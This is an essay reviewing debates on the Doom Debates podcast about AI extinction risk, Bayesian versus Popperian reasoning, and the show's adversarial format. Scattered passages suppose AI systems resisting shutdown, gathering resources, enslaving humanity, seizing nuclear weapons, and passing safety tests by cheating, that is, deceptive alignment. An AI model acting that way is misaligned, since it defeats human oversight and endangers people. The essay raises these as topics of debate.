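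Shapira accepted this at once. He said that both sides probably get their hypotheses from similar places, and that Solomonoff induction, his ideal, starts with every hypothesis. The mistake did no lasting damage, but his method makes such mistakes more likely, because a host who keeps a catalogue of standard objections will sometimes mistake a different question for one of them.

The guests also restated Shapira's views, with similar results. Masrani described him as having a fixed set of hypotheses and asked whether that was accurate. Shapira said the set can change.

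He then asked whether an explanation, which Popperians prize most, could be defined as a computer program. Chugg thought not, because such a precise definition would presumably let a computer generate good explanations and settle every argument about which was better. Masrani compared the problem to mathematics, where people keep having to invent new kinds of proof. Shapira used the same comparison to support his own side. Mathematicians write proofs in ordinary language, but somebody could in principle translate each one into the symbols of set theory, so mathematics has an exact account of what a proof is. He thought the Popperians had no such account of an explanation.

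Masrani called this a false analogy because people state hypotheses in natural language, not a formal one. Shapira pointed out that mathematical papers are also written in natural language. He said that "the sun will rise tomorrow" also has a formal counterpart, a program that predicts the data reaching his eyes, though he clarified that he wasn't calling a hypothesis a proof. He was right about the formal counterpart, and Masrani's objection doesn't refute that.

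Chugg then restated Shapira's criticism, as Shapira says he does with his guests' views. In Chugg's version, Bayesians have at least tried to formalize how new hypotheses arise, however idealized the result, while Popperians mock the attempt and "just have words and stuff". Shapira called this roughly accurate, because he thinks formalizing an ideal is progress. Masrani answered that it is progress only for people who think a formalism is necessary, and that Popperians find formalisms useful only in some places.

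That reply identifies the assumption behind the analogy. The comparison with proofs also supports Chugg's view as much as Shapira's. As Chugg said, the hard part is coming up with a proof rather than checking it, and a definition of "proof" doesn't explain how anyone comes up with one. Shapira's best answer was another analogy. He said that the first person to write a chess program that examined every possible move had made progress toward superhuman chess, even though the program would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to run. Chugg said that was fair.

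Shapira's most elaborate test targeted a rule of thumb from the physicist David Deutsch, an admirer of Popper, who says that good explanations are hard to vary, meaning that changing any detail ruins them. Shapira imagined a drunk at a party who flips an ordinary-looking quarter ten times, gets an unremarkable mixture of heads and tails, and announces that this coin always lands in exactly that sequence. Deutsch's rule appears to favor the drunk's theory over "it's a fair coin", because the drunk's theory is very specific and so seems hard to vary, while the fair-coin theory could easily have been "it's a 60–40 coin".

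A Bayesian can handle the case exactly. A fair coin has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing any given sequence of ten flips, and the drunk's coin is certain to produce his, so the evidence favors his theory by 1,024 to 1. But there is one such theory for each of the 1,024 possible sequences. Shapira gave a trick coin about a 3% chance overall. If he divides that equally among the 1,024 theories, the two factors cancel, and the drunk's theory ends up at 3%.

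Masrani said he would flip the coin again. When Shapira ruled that out, Masrani complained that Shapira was asking how a Popperian would deal with the problem while forbidding the Popperian method. Shapira then accused Masrani and Chugg of choosing an arbitrary hypothesis, and Masrani replied that he had "put a thousand words in our mouths". This objection was fair, since neither guest had proposed the fair coin as a theory. Chugg explained that they would bet against the drunk because no plausible mechanism could make a coin do this. Shapira accepted that knowledge of physics resolved the case, and said he would probably have to invent a toy universe to challenge them properly.

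The test also relied on the assumption that reasoning is mainly about forming the best belief from the evidence at hand, because it ruled out a second flip. Chugg had said the two camps differ on this point, with Bayesians seeking accurate beliefs given what they know now and Popperians seeking ways to find out more. The example still got him to state this difference plainly, which many of Shapira's direct questions failed to do.

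### Kenneth Stanley's superintelligence without goals

Kenneth Stanley led OpenAI's open-endedness team from 2020 to 2022 and co-wrote *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, which argues that setting an ambitious objective ruins the chance of reaching it. Most of the 157-minute Doom Debates episode *Debate with a former OpenAI Research Team Lead* (2025) is about his claim that goals won't guide a superintelligence. He expects it to be open-ended, meaning that it will explore whatever looks interesting without a set goal. He models this on evolution and human civilization. Evolution produced flight, photosynthesis and the human mind without aiming at any of them, and he treats survival as a constraint that every lineage must satisfy, not as a target.

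Stanley wouldn't give a P(doom). He said it was above zero but changed a lot from day to day, and he worried that a number would distract from his main point. He thinks both optimists and pessimists are preparing for a machine that pursues goals, and that an open-ended one would be dangerous in a different way. The danger worried him enough that he had stopped working on AI.

The two men tested Stanley's claim on the history of computing. Stanley said that someone who set out to build a computer in 1844, about a century before the early electronic computer ENIAC, would have failed, because computers needed vacuum tubes, and those came from people following their curiosity about something else. Shapira said that such a person merely lacked intelligence, and that a superintelligence could have planned the whole route. Stanley replied that a superintelligence would have better hypotheses but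 would still have to test them one after another.

The example doesn't settle their disagreement. Humans' failure in 1844 doesn't show what a far smarter mind could foresee, and Shapira's answer assumes that intelligence can replace most of the experiments, which Stanley denies. A better question would have been which experiments a superintelligence could skip. But according to a listener who reviewed the debate on LessWrong, Shapira changed the subject to a line in Stanley's book. The reviewer thought Shapira had made the same mistake earlier, when Stanley first said that superintelligence must be open-ended and Shapira went back to arguing about evolution.

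Stanley himself complained about being led. Shapira had pressed him to describe evolution as pursuing at least modest objectives once a useful adaptation is close. Stanley partly went along, then said the argument had caused him to "contort myself in a way that I don't prefer". Guests can back away from a restatement, as Shapira says they should, but by then Stanley had spent some time defending his view in terms he rejects.

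The reviewer credited Shapira with pinning down one crux well. Shapira asked whether humans are better than chimps at optimizing, or steering events toward a chosen result. Stanley said yes, but that this wasn't the important difference. Shapira then asked whether some AI would dominate humans in the same way, whether or not that was important. Stanley said no, and that humans might already be near the limit, because nobody can see far enough ahead to plan an ambitious invention. The chimp comparison worked because it started from something Stanley accepted and let him explain why the pattern should stop with humans.

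The reviewer also wanted Shapira to ask whether an open-ended AI would resist being switched off, or gather resources for its explorations. This repeats the argument about the mice's territory, and it would have suited Stanley's position because it doesn't depend on the AI having a fixed goal. Shapira did ask about instrumental convergence in general, and Stanley rejected it as an assumption about goal-seeking machines. Shapira also suggested that an AI that became interested in going to Pluto might enslave humanity to get there. Stanley thought it would have too many other interests to do that for the sake of one.

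Stanley caused some of the confusion. The reviewer found most of his claims unjustified and was baffled when he said that what matters in evolution is what's interesting, without making clear to whom. When pressed on the word later, Stanley said that what is interesting is subjective but that people largely agree about it.

In his closing summary, Shapira said that Stanley had a significant P(doom), but that his hopes for "good divergence" made him think by default that things would probably be okay. This surprised the reviewer, because Stanley had repeatedly called open-endedness dangerous and said that people were preparing for the wrong threat. Shapira added that it could all backfire, so he didn't present Stanley as an optimist, but he left out the warning that Stanley came on the show to give. The reviewer mentions no correction.

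## Whether the format is too adversarial to change minds

Shapira was able to sum up Stanley's position because he hosted the debate as well as arguing in it. On Doom Debates, he also chooses the questions, restates the answers, and publishes the clips and analysis afterward. A guest who feels cornered may hold their position more firmly, and a listener who notices the host's control may discount the result. Brodski's "train fatigue" and the review of the Stanley debate each contain part of this complaint.

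### Opponent, referee and editor

Shapira thinks society needs a "discourse referee" to call out people who win debates with low blows. He told the Bayesian Conspiracy hosts that, until it has one, his show can be a "sanctuary" where people debate him, or debate each other under a moderator he trusts. When they debate him, there is no separate referee. He jokes about this in his Logic Cop segments, where he dresses up as a policeman to point out flaws in somebody's logic.

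Shapira also decides which answers count as reasonable. He told Liam Robins, a math student at George Washington University, that any P(doom) from 10% to 90% is in the "sane zone", and that he would strongly suspect someone at 4% of being dumb. Robins had started the episode at 3%. When he reached 8%, Shapira counted him as in the zone, allowing for a margin of error.

In the same episode, the choice of questions mattered more. Robins worked through Shapira's 11-stop version of the Doom Train and got a 38% chance of doom. He then cut this to about 3% for reasons that weren't among the stops: earlier predictions of doom had failed, the best forecasters put the risk far below 1%, and insiders at AI companies and in government seemed calm. Shapira complained that these adjustments felt tacked on and that everything should be a stop on one train. But most of the stops are claims about AI, so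 a guest who only answers them may never mention that good forecasters disagree.

Robins kept his position, saying that someone who felt 99% sure vaccines were dangerous should still move a long way toward the expert consensus. It helped that he had written down his adjustments before coming on the show.

Shapira's LessWrong post *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk* recommends his own "highlights and analysis" version of the two-hour debate to most casual readers. Anyone who took this advice heard Hanson's case with his opponent's commentary added. The post is fair. It gives Hanson's P(doom), below 1%, next to Shapira's, and says the debate brought out some of their cruxes but "by no means all".

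The highlight reels don't seem to be chosen to favor Shapira. Noah Smith's second appearance, in March 2026, opens with Smith telling Shapira that his record of getting governments to adopt AI safety policy is "nil" and "pathetic". The reel for Mike Israetel's second debate, two months later, ends with Israetel demanding to know how a superintelligence would get hold of 1,000 nuclear weapons. The reels are meant to keep viewers watching, and a guest's best moment can do that as well as Shapira's.

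### Camping and scouting

Shapira openly takes a side. He told the Bayesian Conspiracy hosts that in a shooting game he would be a "camper", a player who sits in one good spot and shoots whoever comes past, and that Doom Debates is more or less the same thing.

Steven Zuber, Brodski's co-host, recognized the feeling from years of arguing about religion online. By the fiftieth time he heard an objection, he knew exactly what he would say, however much he tried to treat it as new. He said camping isn't a "scout mindset", the writer Julia Galef's term for trying to see what is true rather than defend a position.

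Shapira replied that the world needs campers, because too many people are ignoring AI and somebody has to keep making the case. He pointed to Sam Harris, Daniel Dennett, Richard Dawkins and Christopher Hitchens, who repeated similar arguments against religion and, he thinks, moved society forward a little. He added that he does try to maintain a scout mindset, and cited his restatements of guests' views as evidence.

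The two replies are in tension. Repeating a case makes sense for someone who is already confident in it, but a scout has to be ready to find out that it's wrong. Shapira could do his scouting before a debate and his camping during it, and his preparation for Hanson, among the three most thorough he had done, looked something like that. He went back through Hanson's writing and recorded a couple of practice episodes, including the one in which he argued Hanson's side. But he compared these episodes to Rocky's training fights, which suggests he was preparing to win rather than to test his own view. The two men ended up disagreeing about as much as they had before.

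In February 2026, Shapira spoke at the Frame Fellowship, a program for video makers, where a fellow asked how he copes with hate. He said he gets little of it, perhaps a couple of commenters calling a video dumb for every fifty who are nice, and that he cares less than most people what others think. He advised focusing on the mission if you are confident in it and part of your audience is with you. This is sensible advice about insults, but it doesn't help with a criticism like Zuber's, because a camper is confident too.

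Brodski asked whether guests get angry at being challenged so directly. Shapira said it works out well. He may feel he spent the whole episode showing that a guest was wrong, but the guest goes home happy and suggests another round. The guest's followers say the guest "slayed" him, and his own followers say the opposite. He likened a debate to a hologram toy where everybody sees the picture they expect.

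If that happens, committed viewers on both sides learn very little. Shapira says he really debates for a "hidden audience of independents", who change their minds slightly with each episode. This is plausible. Brodski said that he took months to stop believing in God and that no single conversation did it. He also thought the public debates over atheism had influenced their audience, even though they were mostly displays of skill.

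But Shapira offered no measurement of these independents. Watch-hours, his preferred metric, don't distinguish fans from doubters. He could poll viewers before and after an episode, as the Munk Debates in Toronto do with their audiences. He told the fellows that those debates are one of the few forums of the kind society needs.

### Guests who moved, and one who moved the host

Shapira says a guest's P(doom) usually doesn't change. In mid-2025 he said his greatest victory was a rise of five percentage points in one guest's P(doom), in an episode he hadn't yet released. That guest was almost certainly Robins, whose episode came out on 15 July 2025.

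Raising the probability of doom from 3% to 8% multiplies the odds by about 2.8, from 3/97 to 8/92. Shapira guessed on air that this was like going from 50% to more than 90%. The same increase in odds would take 50% to about 74%, which is still a large shift for an hour's conversation.

Robins had published two figures before the episode came out. *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2025) gave the first on 12 June, after a live debate with Shapira at Manifest, a forecasting conference. By 23 June he had revised it to 3.38%, the figure he brought to the show. He told Shapira that an Anthropic paper on misaligned AI agents had recently made him much less hopeful that AI would be aligned by default. Both figures predate his appearance on the show, so they can't show whether the 8% lasted.

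Robins (2026) revised the whole calculation in a later post, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, published on 6 August 2026. The superforecasters in the table below are people with the best records in forecasting competitions.

| | Before the episode | End of the episode | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate from the Doom Train | about 38% | about 38% | 42.2% |
| Past predictions of doom failed | × 0.75 | × 0.8 | dropped |
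| Superforecasters expect survival | × 0.2 | × 0.4 | 60% weight on their estimate |
| Insiders seem calm | × 0.6 | × 0.7 | dropped |
| P(doom) | 3.38% | about 8% | 17.42% |

The new figure is a weighted average of Robins's own 42.22% and the superforecasters' median of 0.88% for an AI catastrophe by 2050:

0.88 + (42.22 − 0.88) × 0.4 ≈ 17.42

Robins says most of the rise comes from the change in method, and the arithmetic supports this. If he had kept his old Doom Train estimate of 37.5% and changed only the method, he would have reached about 15.5%.

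Shapira had attacked all three adjustments. His argument against the first was that survivors will always look back on a past without extinction, whatever is about to happen to them. Robins now gives this argument as one of his reasons for dropping that adjustment. Shapira answered the third by reading out praise from former security officials for a new book on AI doom and saying that the people in charge are usually improvising. Robins now calls his own trust in insiders naive. He also points out that AI companies have become much more open about the danger over the past year, which Shapira can't take credit for.

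Most of Robins's change on the show came from doubling the superforecaster multiplier from 0.2 to 0.4. His new 60% weight also multiplies his own estimate by 0.4, so the one adjustment he kept is still about where he left it after talking to Shapira. He calls the 60% largely arbitrary, though, and the match could be a coincidence.

*My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* compares the new figure with 3.38% and never mentions the 8%. Robins thanks Shapira for the Doom Train and for having him on the show, but doesn't say that Shapira changed his mind. Even at the end of the episode, Robins said his gut feeling was about 5%. Most likely, the debate weakened some of his reasons for optimism, and a year of events and further thought accounted for the rest of the increase.

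Robins also suited this format unusually well because he had put a number on each part of his reasoning, which few guests do. Shapira could attack one part, and Robins could change it without giving up the others.

Other increases are harder to credit to the show. Shapira (2026) advertised an increase by the streamer Destiny in *Destiny Raises His P(Doom) At The End*, but Destiny had been agnostic about AI doom, and an undecided guest has less to give up. Shapira announced another in *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, the episode in which Noah Smith attacked Shapira's record. Smith had come back to explain a change he had already written about in his newsletter, so that conversation can't have caused it, though an earlier one might have helped.

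Smith attacked the way Shapira and Yudkowsky try to persuade governments. He said they talk to policymakers as if they were on LessWrong, and that this "anti-works". In the highlights, Shapira responded by asking whether Smith was personally happy that Shapira was failing, and Smith said Shapira wasn't examining why. Shapira's response was poor because it asked about Smith's motives when he could have disputed Smith's specific explanation.

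Shapira has changed his mind on the show too. When Zuber asked him for an example, he named gradual disempowerment, a scenario in which people slowly lose their economic leverage even without FOOM. He had thought unemployment wasn't a problem until David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, persuaded him that it was.

Shapira did change his mind here, but the change was easy to make because it added another route to doom and left his probability of doom at 50%. It also didn't come from a debate. When he recommended the Duvenaud episode to listeners, he said he was basically interviewing Duvenaud.

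### When Shapira has to defend

Israetel's first debate with Shapira, in May 2025, is the show's most popular episode. They ended by agreeing to disagree about whether a superintelligence would use every atom on Earth or keep humans to study. In *Dr. Mike Israetel Returns to Debate* (2026), Shapira asked for his latest P(doom), and Israetel said it was a "bunch of zeros repeating".

Shapira thought everybody should get to at least 1%, and suggested that China's government might make a breakthrough and end up with ten times the economy and military strength. Israetel said this would take years, during which American spies would steal the method. Shapira took him to be denying FOOM, a rapid burst of AI self-improvement. Israetel replied that he saw "a foom everywhere". He thought at least four companies were advancing so fast that none could get far enough ahead to shut down the rest.

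In that exchange, Israetel and Shapira separated the question of how fast AI improves from the question of whether one system ends up in charge, which a single stop about speed would combine. This took under five minutes, and their friendliness probably helped, since Israetel had just spent some time correcting Shapira's pull-ups. They found a crux even though Israetel's number hadn't changed in a year.

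Shapira then set out his own mainline scenario, loss of control, and Israetel attacked it. With his question about the nuclear weapons, which the show put in the highlights, Israetel was asking how the AI in Shapira's scenario went from being "one steering wheel turn away" from doing something terrible to having a nuclear arsenal.

Three days after that episode, Doom Debates held a livestream with "Liron Caught Rationalizing!?" in its title. A live Q&A had been advertised in March as including "Liron Updates His Views!" Shapira is willing to advertise his mistakes, or at least the suspicion of them, but the livestream's title is also meant to attract clicks and doesn't establish that he was rationalizing.

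The format at LessOnline, in June, gave him even less control. Each of his three claims got 15 minutes, and Nagel called the next challenger whenever half the audience raised their flags. Shapira had promised to say why he believed each claim, but he opened the first one, that godlike AI is coming soon, by asking his challenger why he disagreed. On the second, that humanity won't align the first superintelligences, he again invited the challenger to begin. When the challenger asked for his reasons, Shapira said "You're right" and gave them.

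The first claim turned out to be fairly flexible about timing. When one challenger, Igor, doubted that godlike AI would come before 2032, Shapira said that 2032 was soon. He told the next person who asked ten years, and said that 2050 would still be "pretty soon". When this challenger said he was less sure about 20 years, Shapira proposed that they agreed it would probably happen by then, but the challenger said no, he was just uncertain. A claim that allows for 2050 is much easier to defend than the wording suggests, and the audience learned that it allowed for 2050 only because someone asked.

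On alignment, Shapira compared an AI that passes its safety tests to a student who gets an A by cheating. A challenger named Ishan restated this argument, much as Shapira restates his guests' arguments. Ishan took it to assume that AIs want to kill humans by default and that training only hides this desire. He argued that a new model is blank and has no such desire.

Shapira could have corrected Ishan by pointing out that a student can cheat without hating the teacher. Instead he said he had "a bigger frame" and compared superintelligent replicators to the rise of life on Earth, a state that the universe was bound to reach. Ishan said there were "a lot of assumed premises in there" and asked for evidence. Shapira had just begun to answer when the flags went up.

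On Twitter, Shapira objects to people who change the subject before settling the first one, and he had now done it himself, though openly. Ishan's turn lasted about five minutes, and the other challengers before the last one on the second claim got two to four. Shapira says he can need two hours to establish what a guest believes, but his challengers at LessOnline had almost no time to establish what he believes. He also couldn't tell from the vote whose argument had failed. He told the challengers not to take the flags personally, because some were probably meant for him.
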